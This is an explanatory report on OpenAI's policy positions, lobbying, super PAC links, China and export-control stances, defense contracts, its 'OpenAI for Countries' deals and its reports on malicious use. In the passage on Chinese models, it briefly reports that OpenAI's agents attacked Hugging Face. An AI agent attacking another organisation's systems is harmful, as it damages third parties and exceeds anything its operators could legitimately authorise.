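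Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support", which falls short of an endorsement. The main dispute is over preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn today's floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock considers it the best federal framework yet proposed, but would not pass it as written. He would accept replacing the three states' frontier safety laws with stronger federal versions, but thinks courts would probably read the draft as overriding more than those laws. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws only on the same frontier risks, so its written request is closer to Bullock's position than to the draft. Lehane did not address the difference in his July post.

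Bullock also complains that the draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar gap.

Anthropic went a little further with a draft bill, circulated in October, that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety advocates still found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The draft would also override SB 53. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

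Lehane's September appeal to Congress did not say which bill OpenAI wanted. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Technology companies also lost a Senate fight over preemption. By late November, Congress was considering a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would give OpenAI the compulsory rules it asked for in June, but not the preemption.

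The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the lack of a veto-proof majority to favor lighter rules, because President Trump's administration wants to regulate AI as little as possible.

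### Spending on federal lobbying

OpenAI spent very little on federal lobbying in 2023, the year Altman became a familiar figure in Washington. Its spending rose almost sevenfold in 2024 and has kept growing.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
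| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap (2026), an unsigned website that cites Senate filings. OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from the campaign-finance group Issue One, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. These are not ideal sources, but OpenAI's three yearly figures fit the Revolving Door Project's total of $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) has the first-quarter amounts, and Quartz (2026) has the second-quarter amounts and Anthropic's 2025 total.

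*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same period, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI still spends fairly little compared with large technology companies, and Anthropic has outspent it since 2025.

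The filings list the topics a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. OpenAI's filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. The federal totals also exclude lobbying at the state level, where OpenAI appears to have had its clearest successes.

### Leading the Future

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future by June 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. That is about five times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. The Brockmans separately gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

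Leading the Future favors rapid AI development and lighter regulation. In 2025 it and Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that need not disclose its donors, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Leading the Future's network also spent heavily against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his House primary. The super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after sending $10 million to each of two affiliates, according to an election filing covered in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

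On June 1, OpenAI denied directing the group in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity.

Transformer reported that the statement left out Lehane's role in advising on the creation of the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliates. It also reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked. Lehane has acknowledged that the founders consulted him, but says he is not currently involved.

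On May 3 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

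Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. That would fit the denials, because Brockman's money could reach Build American AI through Leading the Future, which funds the nonprofit, without a direct donation from him. Leamer's messages are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI paid, but better evidence that someone inside the operation considered it an OpenAI project.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among companies and executives that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. It does not give OpenAI's share. The June statement ruled out donations to super PACs, candidates and campaigns but did not mention nonprofits generally, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

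The super PAC's positions have since moved toward OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor. This could be a sign of OpenAI's influence or a practical response to laws that had already passed. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed state AI laws, so the group's main donors disagreed about them.

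Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts OpenAI's support for state laws with the super PAC's spending to override them, and argues that both are about who writes the rules. This explains the apparent contradiction well. Reverse federalism also ends in preemption, so the company and the super PAC could both want preemption but disagree about how strict the federal law should be.

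### Employees and subpoenas

Some of the pressure on Lehane came from inside the company. An employee told Transformer that staff had raised concerns about Leading the Future and some of OpenAI's policy actions. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, and the June statement followed shortly afterward. Employees had also expressed disappointment with OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill in the weeks before the company withdrew that support. Transformer relies on one unnamed employee for its account of the meeting. The timing doesn't prove that staff caused either decision, but it makes their influence likely.

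Several employees publicly welcomed the statement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said staff could now show it to people who work in Congress. Some also gave money to the other side. Axios reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC, which supports AI safety rules.

OpenAI's treatment of its outside critics had already caused controversy. Politico reports that in 2025 the company subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53. It also subpoenaed other advocacy groups, including the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded that October that Encode had backed Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. That explains why OpenAI would ask about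 money from Musk, which is fair, but it is a poor reason to demand documents about a state safety bill.

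## China, chips and national security: statements and deals

"Democratic AI" is OpenAI's phrase for AI built and governed by the United States and its allies, as opposed to AI shaped by authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Since 2024 the company has used the idea to argue for more power plants, favorable copyright rules and easier sales abroad. By September 2026 it also wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Its deals have been less consistent with the idea. The first partner in its program for spreading democratic AI was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a monarchy with a poor record on political rights.

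### The argument for "democratic AI"

In a Washington Post article on July 25, 2024, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power, with "no third option." He warned that authoritarian governments with a lead could build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He wanted better security at AI labs, far more data centers and power plants, a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new ways of setting global norms. The day before, he had told Axios (2024) that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win.

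OpenAI assumes that one side will lead and set the rules for everyone else, and concludes that American companies need to move fast and build a lot of infrastructure. Protecting models from theft and keeping advanced chips away from rivals would also help keep a lead, and neither requires lighter regulation. Altman asked for both in his article. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but said these measures were not enough.

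By March 2025, OpenAI was citing competition with China in support of almost all its policy requests. In the submission to the White House, Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He also wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones lost fair use. In a June paper on energy and data centers, OpenAI (2025) noted that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in a single year.

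OpenAI would have benefited from these policies even if China had no AI industry. The argument could still be right, but each request needs its own evidence. For example, China's reactors are a decent reason to worry about American electricity supply, but they have no bearing on who should own the rights to training data.

The main objection is that talking about a race makes the race worse. If each government expects the other to press ahead regardless, both will see caution as losing and accept risks that neither would otherwise accept. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff". OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It wrote in its June 2026 blueprint that competitive pressure among developers could intensify without shared measurements of recursive self-improvement.

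Long before Altman's article, in 2017, China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so OpenAI didn't start the rivalry. His rhetoric probably had little effect on Beijing, but it could matter more in Washington, where OpenAI was citing the race as a reason to avoid binding rules.

That use of the argument had weakened by September 2026, when Lehane wrote that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone". He argued that safeguards were part of winning because people and governments had to trust the technology enough to adopt it. American leadership was still his goal, but he did not mention China in the post, and he now used leadership as a reason for regulation.

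### Working with China

OpenAI was open to including China in global AI governance before September. On May 13, 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member. He compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that White House officials had indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, so Lehane was taking some political risk.

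In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. On September 21, just after those talks, OpenAI proposed shared international measures for classifying, tracking and reporting incidents, both in testing and in real use. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, expected industry recommendations to heavily influence how Washington coordinates with China. A day later, Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, covered an interview with Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and described communication between the two countries as a "starting place".

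Altman addressed the UN Security Council on September 23. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he said that no person, company or country should use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, and that people must reject that logic even when it favors them. This differs sharply from his 2024 article, in which he wrote that nations and technologists with a lead had a responsibility to choose the world's path.

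The change has limits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was still publicly rejecting AI guardrails while his officials held the dialogue. OpenAI also kept competing with Chinese companies for customers. In October its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that businesses should prefer Western models for cybersecurity. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (Global Times, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, quoted an expert who attributed her remarks partly to commercial pressure.

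Global Times has an obvious interest in saying so, but an incident earlier in the year supports the expert's point that a model's nationality is a poor guide to its usefulness. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), when OpenAI's agents attacked the American company Hugging Face, Hugging Face found another US company's model too restricted to help with its defense and turned to a Chinese open model. One incident can't settle which country's models are safer, but this one shows that safeguards on American models can make them less useful to defenders.

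Contact continued below the level of governments in October, when a Beijing-based AI safety group met OpenAI employees in San Francisco and discussed the possibility of a coordinated international slowdown, according to Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026). A meeting with staff does not commit the company to anything, but the subject is close to what Lehane had asked governments to consider a month earlier.

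### Export controls

OpenAI's most detailed position on chips is in the March 2025 submission. It was a response to the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January to control where advanced chips could go. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one:

| Tier | Biden-era rule | OpenAI's proposal |
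|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close allies, with few limits | Allies and any other country that commits to democratic AI principles and is unlikely to let chips leak |
| II | Most other countries, with caps on how much computing power they could import | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other US technology reach Tier III, with stricter security but no national caps |
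| III | China and other countries under US arms embargoes, with almost no access | China, a few countries aligned with it, and others under US arms embargoes, with strict controls |

The American Action Forum, a policy institute, also noted how closely the proposal resembled the existing rule, but the changes matter more because they would have opened most of the world to American data centers. Lehane openly described the countries that might choose American technology as a "Serviceable Addressable Market", a term companies use for the customers they can realistically reach. He wanted the US government to coordinate global bans on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese government.

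He also proposed security conditions for data centers in Tier I countries. These could include a ban on relationships with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries, and on using the data centers for military or intelligence missions by "human rights violators". For Tier II, he suggested developing hardware that would make chips harder to divert. The test for getting into Tier I is vaguer than these conditions. A country could qualify by committing to principles that the US government had written, and Lehane did not say who would check whether it kept to them.

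The Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

That August, Altman said he doubted that chip restrictions would hold China back. "I'd love an easy solution," he said, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*. "But my instinct is: That's hard." Chinese companies were already turning to chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, according to Newsio (2025). Altman said competition from Chinese open models had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He feared that developers worldwide would otherwise build mostly on Chinese ones.

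Ten months later OpenAI asked policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in computing power. This isn't strictly a reversal, since someone who thinks controls leak may want to fix them. But OpenAI did not explain what had changed since Altman's remarks, specify which loopholes it meant, or name a particular chip or sale. In August 2025 the US government had let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. OpenAI did not say in the blueprint whether it would count licensed sales like these as loopholes.

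OpenAI called leadership in computing power "a frontier safety strategy". The strongest argument for this is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when a model looks dangerous, but that only works if the country is willing to do so. In 2025 OpenAI had treated a narrowing lead as a reason to hurry, and the June blueprint left the decision to release a model with its developer.

### Defense work

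In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity. That October, on the day President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI published a post on its approach to national security. In it, the company repeated the argument from Altman's July article that democracies should lead in AI, and used it to justify working with defense agencies.

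In the March 2025 submission, Lehane wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for work such as satellite imagery analysis or classified nuclear tasks. Some agencies would probably need to run the models on their own premises. He also wanted faster security clearances, which could take a year or longer, for labs "committed to supporting national security".

Three months later, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The department's notice described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "warfighting" and put more emphasis on administration, health care for service members and cyber defense. Both descriptions can be accurate.

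A larger dispute came in February 2026, when the government moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

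Critics objected that the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", so its limits seemed to depend on existing law and Pentagon policy, which leave room for some kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and that its staff with security clearances would stay involved. Within days it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment improved the contract and was good evidence that the critics had found a gap.

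The limits on weapons are harder to judge. In April, Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, said defense agencies would need "appropriate human judgment" when they adopt advanced AI, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses almost the same phrase and does not require a person to approve every attack, so OpenAI's language is closer to the department's existing policy than to a ban.

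### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a program for countries that wanted to build on what it called "democratic AI rails" (OpenAI, 2025). It would help governments build data centers and offer versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, especially in health care and education. Partner countries would help pay for the infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). OpenAI planned to coordinate the program with the US government and aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase.

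The UAE was the first country to join the program. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published the same month, announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The partners included Oracle, Nvidia and G42, an Emirati AI company. The UAE would also invest in OpenAI's American data centers and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI described the program as "rooted in democratic values".

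Chile's agreement, signed in November 2026, is much smaller. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and help startups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is a non-binding memorandum with no commitment to invest or buy anything. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they decide to develop. The memorandum is therefore partly a way to introduce OpenAI to potential customers. It has the support of a US Commerce Department program that promotes American AI abroad and counts OpenAI as an "anchor partner".

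Among these partners, Chile is a democracy in the ordinary sense, but the UAE is not. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* cites Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on the UAE's repression of dissent, arbitrary detention and lack of independent media.

OpenAI never promised to work only with democracies, so its own definition of democratic AI is a fairer test. In March 2025 Lehane defined it by three principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct their tools, and "preventing government use of AI tools to amass power and control their citizens". The third principle is the hardest for the UAE project to meet. OpenAI's main local partner is G42, and Fortune (2024) reported that the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls it.

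In February 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported on plans for a UAE version of ChatGPT. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* had already asked whether a localized ChatGPT would discuss dissent, religious freedom or women's rights in the same way everywhere, and criticized OpenAI for never setting out the boundaries.

OpenAI mostly replies by warning about what China would do otherwise. Lehane argued in 2025 that China would pressure countries that needed AI and infrastructure funding to use Chinese systems, and that investors would fund Chinese-backed projects if the United States was slow. This argument has some force in the UAE, where American pressure had already changed G42's behavior: the company said in 2024 that it would scale back its presence in China to satisfy Washington. In a paper on security for partner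 countries, OpenAI also promised to control access tightly, requiring its direct approval, and to conduct reviews before each deployment of new models.

These answers address Chinese influence and model theft, but they do much less for an Emirati citizen whose government might use the technology for surveillance. In practice, "democratic" seems to mean aligned with the United States, which is a coherent foreign policy but a misleading use of the word. Hendrix (2025) asked whether close partnership with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI while democracy was faltering in America.

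Partners also take on a risk. In FT中文网's *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, an opinion writer warned that they would come to depend on American technology, and therefore on the priorities of whoever was president. Chile risks little because it can walk away from a memorandum, but a country that helps pay for a data center full of American chips has much more to lose. The UAE was nevertheless expanding the relationship, with four more deals in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 that covered government permits and investments.

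### Reports on malicious use

The groups in OpenAI's malicious-use reports, some linked to foreign governments, mostly add AI to methods they already use. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes scammers who wanted to make fewer errors, and a likely Russian operation that used several companies' models.

The August 2026 case shows how modest the role of AI can be. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". The users wrote prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from Russia, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of their native language. They mainly used it to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website had an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

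OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 of the institute's articles, which ChatGPT did not write, and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. One on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another, apparently machine-translated, called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

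The posts typically got few views, but a group of related Telegram channels did better, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of the third of six levels on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. An earlier operation did even worse on X, where its core Africa-focused account had 172 followers (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI considered the fake institute more important than its audience because the operators could have expanded it later.

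Outsiders can compare the copied articles with their public originals and look at the Telegram channels. But they have to trust OpenAI on the link to Russia, because the company published no account data and did not say how many accounts it had banned. It also did not explain how it chose the 36 articles. It acknowledged that it could not determine how a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute were connected to the operators in Russia.
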